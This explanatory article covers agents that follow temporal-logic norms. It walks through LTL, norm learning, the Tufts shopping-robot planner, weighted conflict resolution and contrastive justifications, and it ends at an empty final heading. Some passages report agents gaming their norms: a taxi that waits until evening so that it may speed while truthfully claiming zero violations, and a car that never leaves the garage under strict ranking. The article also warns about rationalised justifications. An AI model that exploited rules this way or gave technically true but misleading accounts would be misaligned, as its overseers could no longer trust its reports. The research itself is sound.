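# Justifying an agent's decisions by the temporal-logic norms it has learned

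## Norms, temporal logic and what a justification is

Robots and software agents that act among people have to follow rules of conduct while they do their tasks. In one line of research, the agent's rules are formulas of temporal logic, a family of formal logics for statements about how events unfold over time. The agent plans its actions to break these rules as little as possible. When a person asks why it did something, it names the rules it followed and the rules it broke, and the person can then object to a rule that seems wrong. Much of this work comes from the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University. The researchers borrowed the logic from program verification, where engineers use the same kind of formula to state what a program must and must not do.

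Such an agent treats a norm as a rule of conduct, written as a formula that it tries to satisfy. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) give a richer definition of norms among people. They define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform some action in some context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and enough of them demand that others follow it too. Getting in line to order coffee is a norm, but putting milk in the coffee is only a preference, because plenty of people do it and nobody demands it. A formula captures the instruction but leaves out both conditions, so an agent can easily hold a formula for something the community doesn't actually demand.

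### The shopping robot

The Tufts group's running example is a simulated robot in a shop. In the version that Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) describe in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, the shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot's owner wants both, and the robot has money for only one. It can pick things up, put them down, buy them and leave, and nothing physically stops it from leaving without paying. Basic statements called predicates describe each moment: whether the robot is holding an item, whether it has bought the item, whether it is leaving. The robot has two norms. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", they are:

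G¬(leave ∧ holding ∧ ¬bought)

F(leave ∧ holding)

G means "always" and F means "eventually". The first norm therefore forbids the robot from ever leaving while holding an item it has not paid for. The second requires it to eventually leave while holding the item. In the full version, both norms apply to each object separately, so the robot violates the first once for each item it steals and the second once for each item it leaves behind. The norm against theft has higher priority, so satisfying the second norm for any number of items cannot outweigh a theft.

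Linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic of these formulas, has two more basic operators: X for "at the next step" and U for "until". All four are easiest to grasp on a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions an agent goes through. Take a single item, the watch, and three short trips:

- Purchase: the robot picks up the watch, buys it while holding it, and leaves holding a watch it has bought.
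- Theft: the robot picks up the watch and leaves holding it, unpaid.
- Empty-handed: the robot leaves at once, so the trip has one step.

| Formula | Meaning, from the first step on | A trip that satisfies it | A trip that breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G¬(leave ∧ holding ∧ ¬bought) | At no step does the robot leave with an unpaid item | Purchase | Theft |
| F(leave ∧ holding) | At some step the robot leaves with the item | Purchase | Empty-handed |
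| X holding | At the second step the robot is holding the item | Theft | Empty-handed |
| ¬leave U bought | The robot does not leave before it has bought the item, and it does buy it | Purchase | Theft |

The operators in the last two rows, X and U, differ from English "next" and "until". Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a survey of methods for learning LTL formulas, give the rules for trajectories that end. X followed by a statement is true only if there is a next step and the statement holds there. At the final step of a trip, "X holding" and "X ¬holding" are therefore both false, which the English "next" would not suggest. For U, the second statement has to come true at some step, and the first has to hold at every step before it. A robot that stays in the shop and never buys anything therefore breaks "¬leave U bought" even though it never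 leaves, whereas English "until" need not imply that it ever buys anything.

LTL in its original form describes infinite sequences. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, keep out of the conference room while people are in it, and visit the break room at least once. No finite recording can confirm or refute "infinitely often". Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, exclude such formulas and keep only those that a finite stretch of behaviour can prove broken or prove satisfied. Both shopping norms qualify, though in opposite ways. A single step is enough to prove the theft, but proving that the robot never left with the watch requires checking the whole trip.

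A related logic, signal temporal logic (STL), is used mostly in robotics. Its predicates compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its operators carry time intervals. With time in seconds and distance in metres, G[0,10](distance ≥ 0.5) means "stay at least half a metre away for the next ten seconds". As Manganaris and colleagues explain, STL also gives a trajectory a number, called its robustness, that measures how far the trajectory is from breaking a formula or how badly it has broken it.

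*Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) gives two reasons for using logic instead of the numerical reward that most learning agents pursue. People can read, inspect and correct a formula directly. A formula can also refer to the past and the future, whereas an ordinary reward depends on the present state unless a designer adds the needed memory by hand. The notation suits obligations and prohibitions that apply only in some context. The formula G(C → φ) requires φ whenever the context C holds, and G(C → ¬φ) forbids φ in that context. Real norms would need many such conditions. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in various everyday scenes, 95% of the norms people named belonged to only one scene. The notation suits permissions less well, because a permission rules out no trajectory and so an agent cannot violate it.

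### Learning norms from behaviour

People rarely state their norms, so one idea is to have the agent infer the formulas from what people do. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, treat this as a search for a short formula that the observed trajectories satisfy better than random behaviour would.

They begin by measuring how badly a trajectory τ breaks a candidate formula φ. The measure, a violation cost, counts the steps one would have to delete so that what remains satisfies the formula:

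Viol(φ, τ) = the minimum, over all sets N of steps whose deletion makes τ satisfy φ, of the sum of γ^t for t in N

Here γ is a discount factor below 1, so later steps count a little less. In the theft, deleting the second step (t = 1) is enough to satisfy the norm against stealing, so the cost over the recorded steps is γ. The purchase has a cost of zero. The method then computes the expected cost for an agent that picks its actions at random in the same environment. With m observed trajectories, the score of a formula is the sum of their costs minus m times the random agent's cost, and lower is better. Subtracting the random agent's cost makes the search informative, because "always true" fits random behaviour as well as it fits the observed behaviour and so scores zero.

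The second criterion is the formula's length in symbols. Kasenberg and Scheutz searched with genetic programming, which recombines and mutates formulas over many generations. They kept each formula that no other formula in the run beat on both criteria. They ran the search for formulas beginning with G 20 times on each of two toy problems.

The results show that a learner can infer a badly wrong norm if it ignores what the demonstrator is trying to do. In the first problem, which has only two states, an agent keeps trying to reach a good state, and each attempt succeeds with a probability of 1%. The correct norm is "always good". When the score was based only on the states the agent reached, the correct formula ranked first in just 2 of 20 runs. In the other 18, the top formula was "always false", which nothing can satisfy, with practically the same score and the same length as the correct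 formula. A second version of the score, based on the actions the demonstrator chose, recovered the correct formula in all 20 runs.

The other problem involved a vacuum-cleaning robot with a battery, 77 states and a more complicated norm, roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". No run recovered it. Every run found "the room is always clean" and "the room is always going to be clean at some point". Kasenberg and Scheutz argue, reasonably, that the first of these may describe the behaviour better than the norm they had started from, since it is shorter and produces identical trajectories. But the two formulas part company as soon as the world changes. Give the robot a mop, and one norm still requires vacuuming while the other does not care how the floor gets clean. Nothing in the demonstrations could have told the learner which one the demonstrator meant. (The search was also slow: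 with the action-based score it took about nine hours on average.)

Neider and Roy describe the same difficulty in general terms. If the learner has examples of both good and bad behaviour, it can look for the smallest formula that fits the good and excludes the bad. If some labels are wrong, it can look instead for a formula that misclassifies as few examples as possible. If it has only good examples, the problem is ill-posed, because the smallest formula that fits them is "true". One remedy they report is to ask for the most specific formula below some size, meaning that no other formula below that size fits the examples more tightly. The most specific formula may still be the wrong one.

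Suppose every shopper the robot watches knows in advance what to buy, so none of them ever puts anything back. A random agent would often put things back, so the formula G¬putdown, "never put anything down", fits the shoppers much better than it fits random behaviour. It is also short, with three symbols where the norm against theft has eight. A learner that rewards fit and brevity would therefore favour it, as would one that rewards specificity, even though no shop has this norm.

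Malle and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion from the psychology of human norms. When people obey a prohibition, there is usually no behaviour to observe. The comparison with random behaviour partly solves this, since a random agent would sometimes steal, but it also picks up everything else that people happen not to do. Common behaviour may also reflect only what people like. On a hot beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. To tell the two apart, an observer needs further evidence, such as how much people give up to behave that way or whether others scold those who don't. Malle and colleagues concluded that observation alone would not produce norm-competent agents, and they recommended giving an agent an initial set of legal, moral and social norms, which it then extends and updates. A learned norm is best treated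 as a hypothesis about what a community demands, and someone has to be able to check it.

### Explanation and justification

Checking a norm requires the agent to say which norms it acted on, and the literature distinguishes two kinds of answer, explanation and justification. Letia and Groza (2013), in *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents*, imagine a seller who misses a delivery date. "My supplier has not sent the parts" explains the delay but does not show that the seller was entitled to be late. "An emergency forces me not to deliver" is a justification, because an emergency counts as a reason under the norms. Similarly, the shopping robot could explain not buying the watch by saying that it lacked the money. To justify leaving without the watch, it would have to add that it could otherwise have got the watch only by stealing it, and that its rule against stealing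 outranks its errand.

Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, set justified agency as a challenge for AI research. An agent has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, normative agency if it follows its society's norms as far as possible, and justified agency if it follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them. Langley's example is a driver taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, who speeds, runs red lights and at one point drives on the sidewalk. Afterwards the driver admits breaking traffic law and justifies it by a weightier norm, saying that the friend's life was in danger and that this mattered more. Langley also requires the agent to give its real reasons rather than a plausible story made up afterwards, and concludes that it must make its decisions transparently in the first place.

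He also proposes that any system with the first two abilities will have the third without further machinery. He calls this a hypothesis that needs testing, since norms might demand richer explanations than ordinary goals do. Learned norms cast some doubt on it for a different reason. His definitions refer to the norms of the agent's society. The robot that has learned "never put anything down" can explain itself perfectly well in terms of the norms it has, but it still falls short of justified agency because its society has no such norm.

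Arnold and colleagues are warier of the word "justification". They distinguish accounts of what caused a robot's action, what the action was for, and which norms bore on it. "Explanations are not justifications", they write, and in their view even an explanation that cites norms should aim to describe accurately why the action occurred, not to clear the robot of blame. Talk of justification could invite robots, or their makers, to rationalise. They argue that citing a norm is manipulative if the norm does not really guide the system, and that a robot that says it was "just trying to help" should have some representation of helping that affected what it did.

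The Tufts systems are designed to meet both demands with one answer. For Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, an answer to a why question serves as a justification when its evidence shows that the agent's behaviour satisfied its formulas at least as well as any alternative the questioner has in mind. Because the planner chose the behaviour using the same formulas, the answer should also report what determined the choice, and it is faithful to the extent that it does.

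But the proof is relative to the norms the agent holds. Suppose the robot with the spurious rule picks up the wrong watch. Its norms forbid it to put the watch back or steal it, so it buys it. Asked why, it answers that it must never put down anything it has picked up. The robot has truthfully reported a mistaken norm, and the comparison with the alternatives supports its choice just as it would if the norm were good. This answer is more useful than a respectable reason that played no part in the decision, because the owner learns which rule to object to. The other reason might have satisfied the owner and left the rule in place.

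### Hand-written norms and learned norms

The best-known justification systems have not faced this situation. In both the 2019 and the 2020 demonstrations, the researchers wrote the shopping robot's two norms and set their priorities by hand. They covered learning norms from behaviour in a separate paper, with separate test problems. They did intend to combine the parts. In their slides for *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz listed as a long-term goal an agent that learns its objectives from language and behaviour, acts on them when they conflict, explains itself in terms of them and corrects them where needed. They cited two earlier papers for the learning and for acting under conflict.

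The recent surveys also treat the subjects separately. Neider and Roy (2025) cover how to obtain formulas from examples. Manganaris and colleagues (2026) organise their survey around using formulas to train robots and to verify the trained robots. Neither survey's stated scope includes justifying a single decision to a person who asks about it.

The published systems could not be combined without further work. The 2017 learner returns candidate formulas, and the designer must choose among them. It does not supply the weights or priorities that the justification system needs to determine which of two broken norms was worse. Its experiments considered only formulas that begin with G, so the candidates did not include the robot's instruction to leave with the watch, which begins with F. The sentence generator that Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues built accepts only formulas with a single temporal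 operator at the front. The learner found "The room is always going to be clean at some point" in every run, but this formula has two temporal operators, so the generator could not have translated it into English.

Hand-written norms also limit what we can learn from the demonstrations. Nearly everybody accepts the shopping robot's rules, and its designers knew they were the intended ones. A person could question the robot to find out its norms and how it had applied them, but there was no mistaken norm to discover.

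## How the agent decides when norms conflict

A faithful justification must describe the computation that picked the action. The shopping robot picks its actions with a planner from Kasenberg and colleagues' 2020 paper. The planner combines a model of the shop with a small machine that tracks each norm, then searches the combined model.

### From the shop to a planning problem

The model of the shop is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. A label on each state lists the predicates true in it. Most MDPs also include a numerical reward for the task, but here the norms take its place.

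Norms often depend on the past. A robot that has walked through a forbidden area may be in the same state as one that never entered it. The planner therefore gives each norm an automaton, a machine that moves between a few states depending on which predicates are true at each step. The automaton for the norm against theft has two states, "no theft so far" and "theft", and once it reaches the second it stays there. The automaton for the errand moves from "not yet" to "done".

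Automata this simple are enough because the planner accepts only two kinds of formula. A bad prefix is an opening stretch of a trajectory that breaks a formula whatever happens afterwards, and a good prefix is one that satisfies it whatever happens afterwards. A formula is safe if every infinite trajectory that violates it has a bad prefix. It is co-safe if every infinite trajectory that satisfies it has a good prefix. The norm against theft is safe and the errand is co-safe. (The 2020 paper states the two definitions the wrong way round, but its examples and automata follow the standard sense.)

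The planner then builds the product of the MDP and the automata. With n norms, a state of the product has the form

(s, q₁, …, qₙ)

where s is the state of the shop and qᵢ is the current state of the automaton for norm i. Each action changes s as before, and every automaton moves according to the predicates that are true in the new state. The product state now contains everything about the past that bears on the norms, so the planner can again choose by looking at the present state alone. The price is size, since the number of product states can grow exponentially with the number of norms.

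Each product state has a satisfaction vector with one entry per norm. The entry is 1 if the agent has fulfilled a co-safe norm, −1 if it has broken a safe norm, and 0 otherwise. In both cases the difference between keeping and breaking the norm is 1. The reward for a step is the change in this vector:

R(s, a, s′) = Sat(s′) − Sat(s)

Here s and s′ are the product states before and after action a. Adding up the rewards over a whole trip cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the final satisfaction vector minus the initial one. Maximising the total reward therefore means ending with the best possible satisfaction vector.

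The planner finds the best actions by value iteration. It starts with a guess at the value of every product state. It then scores each action in a state by adding the immediate reward to the value of the next state, averaging over the outcomes if there are several. It replaces the state's value with the highest score and repeats the process for all states until the values stop changing.

### Counting and ranking violations

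When the robot cannot satisfy everything, which vector is better depends partly on how the robot counts violations. Kasenberg and colleagues wrote its norms in violation enumeration language (VEL), an extension of LTL whose predicates can refer to objects. VEL has the usual quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", and adds "costly variables", written in angle brackets. The errand becomes ⟨o⟩.F(leave ∧ holding(o)), and the norm against theft changes in the same way.

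The cost of a VEL norm is the number of objects for which the formula fails. If the norm has several costly variables, the cost is the number of combinations of objects for which it fails. The planner creates a copy of the norm for each object, all with the same weight and priority.

Whether a norm uses "for all" or a costly variable affects the robot's behaviour. Suppose the errand were "for all o, leave holding o". The robot can afford only one of the two items, so unless it stole, it would break this norm once whether it bought one item or none, and it would have no reason to buy even the glasses. With a costly variable, leaving with one item is better than leaving with none.

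Each norm i also has a weight wᵢ and a priority zᵢ. If violᵢ(τ) is the number of objects for which norm i fails on trajectory τ, the violation cost at priority p is

C_p(τ) = Σ wᵢ · violᵢ(τ), summed over all norms i with zᵢ = p

The agent prefers τ to τ′ if C_p(τ) < C_p(τ′) at the highest priority p where the two costs differ. Kasenberg and colleagues write the same test in terms of satisfaction vectors v and v′. They put the weights in a matrix P with one row per priority, and v is better if the highest-priority non-zero entry of P(v − v′) is positive.

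In the shop, the norm against theft has priority 1 and the errand has priority 0, each with weight 1. If the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch, the violation totals are C₁ = 0 and C₀ = 1. If it takes both and pays for one, they are C₁ = 1 and C₀ = 0. The comparison stops at priority 1 because the first option has the lower total there, so the robot leaves the watch.

A designer could get the same effect without priorities by giving the norm against theft a weight larger than the sum of all the lower weights. But that sum grows with the number of objects, which the designer may not know in advance. Priorities also keep a distinction that people may care about, between a norm that has a large weight and one that no combination of lower-priority norms can outweigh.

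Norms don't determine everything the robot does. The two rules don't favour the glasses over the watch, for example, so the answer to "why the glasses?" may be that the norms left the choice open. The planner can also apply a small penalty for each step, ranked below every norm, so that it picks the shortest of several equally good trips.

### The staff aisle

Priorities make the shop an easy case, because the weights never matter. Suppose now that the shop has an aisle for staff only, and that the robot has a shopping list and enough money for everything on it. Two norms of the same priority bear on the trip:

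- "Keep out of the staff aisle", G¬inStaffAisle, with weight 5.
- "Bring each listed item", ⟨o⟩.F(leave ∧ holding(o)), with weight 3 for each missing item.

The robot can reach two of the listed items only through the staff aisle. It can get the rest elsewhere, and it pays for what it takes.

| Course of action | Cost of entering the aisle | Cost of missing items | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
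| Enter and bring both items | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Stay out | 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 |
| Enter but bring only one of them | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The robot enters the aisle because going in is worth 6 − 5 = 1 and staying out is worth 0. It loses 5 when it enters and gains 6 only when it leaves the shop with the two items. Value iteration includes that later gain in the value of entering. An agent that looked only one step ahead would count only the loss and stay out.

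The robot enters the aisle because the total violation weight is 1 lower than if it stays out. With only one item behind the aisle, staying out would have a violation weight of 3, and the robot would stay out. It would also stay out if the aisle norm had a weight above 6, or, however long the list was, if that norm had a higher priority. The norm learner described earlier produces formulas without weights, so the 5 and the 3 must come from another source, and a modest error in either can reverse the decision. A person who thinks the robot should have stayed out may accept both norms and disagree only with one of the weights.

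### Does a longer violation cost more?

In this scheme, the robot receives a penalty of 5 for entering the aisle, whether it stays for a moment or an hour. Once it is inside, the automaton has already reached "broken", so the robot has no norm-based reason to leave quickly or to avoid entering a second time. If the penalty applied to each step in the aisle, a two-step visit would add up to 10 and the robot would stay out.

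An earlier version of the planner, in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017), did count steps. It lets the agent suspend any norm at any step. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton for that step and adds a penalty of w·γᵗ, where w is the norm's weight, t is the step and γ is a discount factor, set to 0.99 in the paper's tests. This measure is close to the count of deleted steps that the norm learner uses. If a system learned norms with one measure and planned with a different one, it would fit its norms to a measure that its planner does not minimise.

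The test agent was a vacuum-cleaning robot with up to four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to itself (200), let no human come to harm (40,000) and don't talk to people while they are speaking (5). In one scenario, a puddle that would damage the robot dries up within three steps. The penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 for waiting and 200 for vacuuming, so the robot waits. In another, the hazard is broken glass, and a human who cannot be warned walks into the room with probability 0.125. Ignoring the glass for even one step has an expected penalty of 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage to itself.

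In the last scenario, the robot can warn the human, who is on the phone and will still be talking with probability 0.8 when the robot arrives. The robot warns the human and then leaves the glass on the floor permanently. The expected cost is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96, compared with 200 for vacuuming, as before.

A room that stays dirty forever accounts for 100 of that 103.96, and only the discount keeps that figure so low. With γ = 0.995, the same room would contribute 200 and the total would be about 204, so vacuuming would become the lesser violation even though no norm or weight had changed. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable. It is also a problem for justification, because an account of this decision that cited only norms and weights would omit the discount factor, on which the decision depended.

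After each step, the 2017 agent also reconsiders which norms to count as suspended at every past step, choosing the lowest-penalty reading that fits what has happened since. An awkward result is that the norms it lists as suspended at step 3 may differ from those it treated as suspended when it acted.

### What the agent has to record

To justify a decision later, the agent needs a record of what went into it. For the staff aisle, the record would contain at least the following:

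- The norms in force, with their weights and priorities: 5 for the aisle and 3 per missing item, at the same priority.
- The predicate values at each step, such as which items were on the list and whether the robot was in the staff aisle.
- The alternatives and their scores: 5 for entering, 6 for staying out.
- The rest of the planner's set-up: its model of what each action would lead to, any discount factor and any rule for breaking ties.

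For the third item, value iteration produces the value of the best continuation from each state rather than a list, so the agent has to store those values for the states it passed through or keep enough information to recompute them. The 2020 system recomputes when someone asks a why question, planning a new trajectory as the foil, the alternative it compares with the real one. The comparison is accurate only if the norms, the weights and the model of the shop are the same as when the robot acted. If the owner has since raised the aisle's weight to 7, the new calculation will find that the robot should have stayed out, which doesn't explain why it went in. Keeping a dated copy of the inputs prevents this.

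### Designs that choose differently

Other researchers have built agents that handle conflicts by different rules. At the staff aisle, these agents would not all act the same way, and some that did would have different reasons.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes a normative supervisor, a module attached to an agent that learns by trial and error from rewards. The supervisor translates the observed state into facts and the norms into rules of defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions in which rules can have exceptions. It also adds a constraint that the agent can take only one action at a time, so an obligation to take one action rules out all others. A theorem prover then determines which actions comply, the supervisor removes the rest, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward. If no action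 complies, a "lesser evil" module scores each one by how much of the norm system it violates. The paper also uses the prover during training, when the agent is punished for each action that fails the check.

At the entrance to the staff aisle, a supervisor that only filters actions would remove "enter" without comparing the 5 with the 6. Staying out breaks no norm at that moment, because items count as missing only when the robot leaves the shop. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, raises the general objection that an action can be legal now and still lead to a violation that the agent cannot avoid later. To justify staying out, this robot could truthfully say only that entering was forbidden and that it had a permitted alternative, not that it had weighed entering the aisle against missing items.

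Restraining bolts influence a learning agent through its reward. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, gave the agent extra reward for satisfying temporal-logic formulas. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, penalised violations instead. An agent rewarded for compliance can gain by prolonging its run, because it also complies with a conditional norm whenever the condition is absent.

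Finding the right penalties by hand takes trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) let the designer rank the norms, then computed the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. They used multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), treating each norm as a separate objective. In one test, a travelling merchant's first priority is to reach the market before sunset and its second is to avoid dangerous areas, although the way to the market leads through one. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. As the ranking required, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area to arrive on time but avoided a second one that led to more resources.

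So the lower-ranked norm had nearly four times the penalty of the higher-ranked one. Presumably the income from selling at the market already draws the merchant there, so that the sunset norm needs only a small push, while the danger penalty has to outweigh the resources beyond the second area. In the staff-aisle example a weight measures how much a norm counts. Here it measures how much it takes to move a particular agent in a particular environment, and anyone who read the penalties as a scale of importance would get the ranking backwards. A faithful justification would have to cite the ranking. (The computation is also expensive. For these two norms it took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.)

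Strict rankings handle risk poorly. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Because every trip risks a collision, the car never leaves the garage. The Tufts planner would do the same, since under uncertainty it compares expected violations, and no gain at a lower priority can make up for a loss at a higher one. The problem doesn't appear in the shop because the outcome of every action there is certain.

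They address this by softening the ranking, scoring a policy by its reward, as a share of the maximum, plus, for each norm i, the degree of compliance multiplied by b^w(i), where w(i) is the norm's rank. A very large b reproduces the strict ranking, while a small b lets a big improvement on a lower norm outweigh a slight loss on a higher one. They tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man, with one norm requiring the player to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points and a lower-ranked norm against eating ghosts at all. The best agent for this pair broke the first norm in under 4% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game on average, close to the one that norm requires.

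In 5.6% of games, though, the agent ate more than one ghost. The conflict between the norms excuses only the first. A justification that cited the conflict would be false for the others, which the agent ate either because the 200 points for a ghost outweighed the penalty or because the neural network misjudged the situation. A planner that solves its problem exactly does not have this difficulty, because every violation it commits follows from comparing costs.

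Alcaraz's own agent estimates the expected number of violations and the expected reward for every action. It considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the one with the highest expected reward. In a worked example, a taxi sees a customer waiting by the road, with a parking spot nearby. Stopping on the road has an expected reward of 100 and driving on at 70 km/h has a reward of 80, but each breaks one norm. Driving at 50 km/h has a reward of 60 and breaks none, so the taxi chooses it. A second version of the rule adds a tolerance for expected violations. With a tolerance of 0.3, an action with 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15 beats one with no violations and a reward of 10.

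If both staff-aisle norms are among those the agent counts, the basic rule sends the robot into the aisle, as the weighted planner does, but only because one violation is fewer than two. The weights play no part. With a single item behind the aisle the two courses would tie at one violation each and the reward would decide, whereas the weighted planner would stay out. An observer who saw only the robot going in could not tell which of the two rules it had followed. (Alcaraz notes that a designer could add weights or a preference order over the norms.)

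During training, models of the stakeholders, such as the taxi company and the police, determine whether each norm applies or an exception defeats it. Alcaraz proposes removing these models from the deployed agent, which protects the stakeholders' private information, and reconnecting them after an accident so that investigators can reconstruct which norms applied. The deployed agent itself holds only its two estimates, and in the basic version the count of violations does not show which norms were violated.

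In one of Alcaraz's experiments, an agent also exploits an exception. The taxi may speed only when it is late, which is defined as having a passenger on board in the evening. In a variant with no penalty for waiting before the pick-up, the trained taxi waited until evening and then drove fast, with zero violations. It could truthfully report that it had broken no norm and was speeding because it was late, but the owner would still not know that it had waited in order to be late.

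## Answering a why question by comparing trajectories

A person who asks the shopping robot "why did you buy the glasses?" usually wants to know why it didn't do something else, such as buy the watch or buy nothing. Researchers call this alternative a foil, and an answer that compares the robot's trip with it a contrastive explanation. *Explainable Planning* (2017), which lists the questions a planning system should be able to answer, dismisses the reply "because it got me closer to the goal", since nearly every step of every plan does that. A good reply normally shows a flaw in a plan that uses the alternative, though showing that the actual plan is no worse is usually enough.

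For an agent with temporal-logic norms, an alternative is flawed if its violation cost is higher than that of the trajectory the agent chose. The 2020 algorithm by Kasenberg and colleagues checks for this by planning a new trajectory with the questioner's alternative as a requirement.

### The algorithm

Questions take the form "Why ψ?", where ψ is a formula that describes the trip. In "Why did you buy the glasses?", ψ is F bought(glasses), and in "Why did you never buy the watch?", it is G¬bought(watch). Like the norms, ψ must be safe or co-safe. Within that limit, a person can ask about single actions, omissions, the order of events or the whole trip.

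Let τ be the trajectory the robot actually followed. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. Check the premise. If τ does not satisfy ψ, the robot replies that ψ is false, and the algorithm stops.
2. Check that ψ was avoidable. The planner looks for a trajectory with ¬ψ as its only norm. If even the best one fails to satisfy ¬ψ, the robot replies that the alternative was impossible.
3. Build the foil. The algorithm adds ¬ψ to the robot's norms, with a weight of 1 and a priority one above the highest existing priority, and plans again. The resulting trajectory τ′ is the foil.
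4. Compare. The algorithm lists the norms that τ violates and the norms that τ′ violates, with evidence for each violation.

Step 3 works because ¬ψ outranks all the robot's real norms, and step 2 has already established that some trajectory satisfies ¬ψ. The planner therefore returns τ′, the trajectory with the lowest violation cost under the robot's real norms among all those on which ψ is false.

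In the shop, where the robot could afford one item and bought the glasses, the algorithm produces four kinds of response.

| Response type | Question | What the algorithm finds | Content of the robot's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premise false | Why didn't you buy anything? | The robot bought the glasses | It did buy the glasses |
| Alternative impossible | Why didn't you buy everything? | No trajectory includes both purchases | Buying everything was impossible |
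| Alternative worse | Why didn't you leave with everything? | The best such trip includes a theft | It could have, but only by breaking a more important norm |
| Alternative equally good | Why did you buy the glasses? | Buying the watch instead also leaves one item behind | It could have avoided buying them without doing worse |

The algorithm has no response for a foil that is better than the actual trip, because it assumes that the robot acted optimally. The robot keeps the result in memory, so the owner can then ask how it would have carried out the alternative, which norms doing so would have broken, and why that would have been worse.

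The response "equally good" can reveal a missing norm. An owner who wanted the watch more than the glasses learns that the robot has no norm for choosing between them, and can add one.

A person or program still has to translate the English question into the right formula. "Why didn't you leave with everything?" means "Why was there some item that you never left with?", but the paper's table of examples has "every item" instead of "some item". The algorithm would stop at step 1 with the printed formula, because the robot did leave with the glasses.

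### The smallest proof of a violation

In step 4, the algorithm supports each violation with what Kasenberg and colleagues call minimal evidence. This is the smallest set of (time, literal) pairs that are true of the trajectory and are enough to prove that it violates the norm, whatever else was true. A literal is a predicate or its negation, such as "holding" or "¬bought".

Take a shop that sells only the watch, and a robot with no money. The robot leaves at once, and its owner asks why it didn't leave with the watch. The foil is to pick up the watch and walk out. Numbering the states from 0, the evidence that the foil breaks the norm against theft is:

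{(2, leftStore), (2, holding), (2, ¬bought)}

At time 2 the robot is outside, it has the watch, and it has not paid. All three pairs are necessary, because without the first the robot might still be in the shop, without the second it might have left the watch behind, and without the third it might have paid.

The actual trip violates the errand norm, F(leftStore ∧ holding), and the evidence is {(0, ¬holding), (1, ¬holding)}. This set need not be unique. The robot was also still in the store at time 0, so (0, ¬leftStore) could replace (0, ¬holding).

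Proving that the robot broke a prohibition takes evidence from one moment, but proving that it failed an errand takes a pair for every moment, because it might have succeeded at any of them. After a trip of 100 steps, the proof that the robot never left with the watch contains 101 pairs. Most people would need only the last pair, since they know that a robot can't leave a shop before it reaches the door. The definition assumes a listener who understands the formula perfectly and knows nothing about the trip. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their system makes fixed assumptions about what the listener knows. They leave the evidence out of the robot's replies, but it can be provided if someone wants more proof.

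This kind of evidence helps a person check the decision because it separates the facts from the norm. For example, an owner who had already paid for the watch online could accept the norm against theft and dispute only (2, ¬bought).

### Why the robot entered the staff aisle

Suppose the owner asks the robot with the shopping list why it went into the staff aisle. Here ψ is F inStaffAisle, which is true of the trip. Its negation, G¬inStaffAisle, is possible because the robot could have stayed out. The algorithm adds this negation at priority 1, above the robot's two norms at priority 0, and plans again. The added formula is identical to one of those norms, which stays in the calculation with its weight of 5. The foil is a trip on which the robot collects everything else on the list and leaves without the two items from the aisle.

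A correct answer therefore has to convey the following:

- The robot broke the norm against entering the staff aisle, which has a weight of 5.
- The best trip that avoided the aisle would have left two listed items behind, at 3 each, for a total of 6.
- The two norms have the same priority, so the lower total decided the matter.

The algorithm's record contains the violated norms and the evidence, but not the weights or priorities. This hardly matters in the original shop, where it is enough to say that the alternative breaks a more important norm. That would be false here, because neither norm outranks the other and a missing item has a lower weight (3) than entering the aisle (5). The robot went in because there were two missing items, which together outweighed entering the aisle. The owner needs to know both weights to decide which one to dispute.

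Shortening the answer can also mislead. When a person asks why the foil would have been worse, the 2019 version of the system gives the shortest list of the foil's violations whose total cost exceeds that of the actual trip. Suppose three items on the owner's list were in the staff aisle, each missing item cost 3, and the actual trip cost 5. Staying out would cost 9, but the robot would mention only two missing items, because their cost of 6 already exceeds 5. An owner who no longer needed one of those two would wrongly conclude that the robot should have stayed out, since 3 is less than 5. The unmentioned third item would have kept the cost of staying out at 6, so the robot would still have gone in.

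### Choosing the foil

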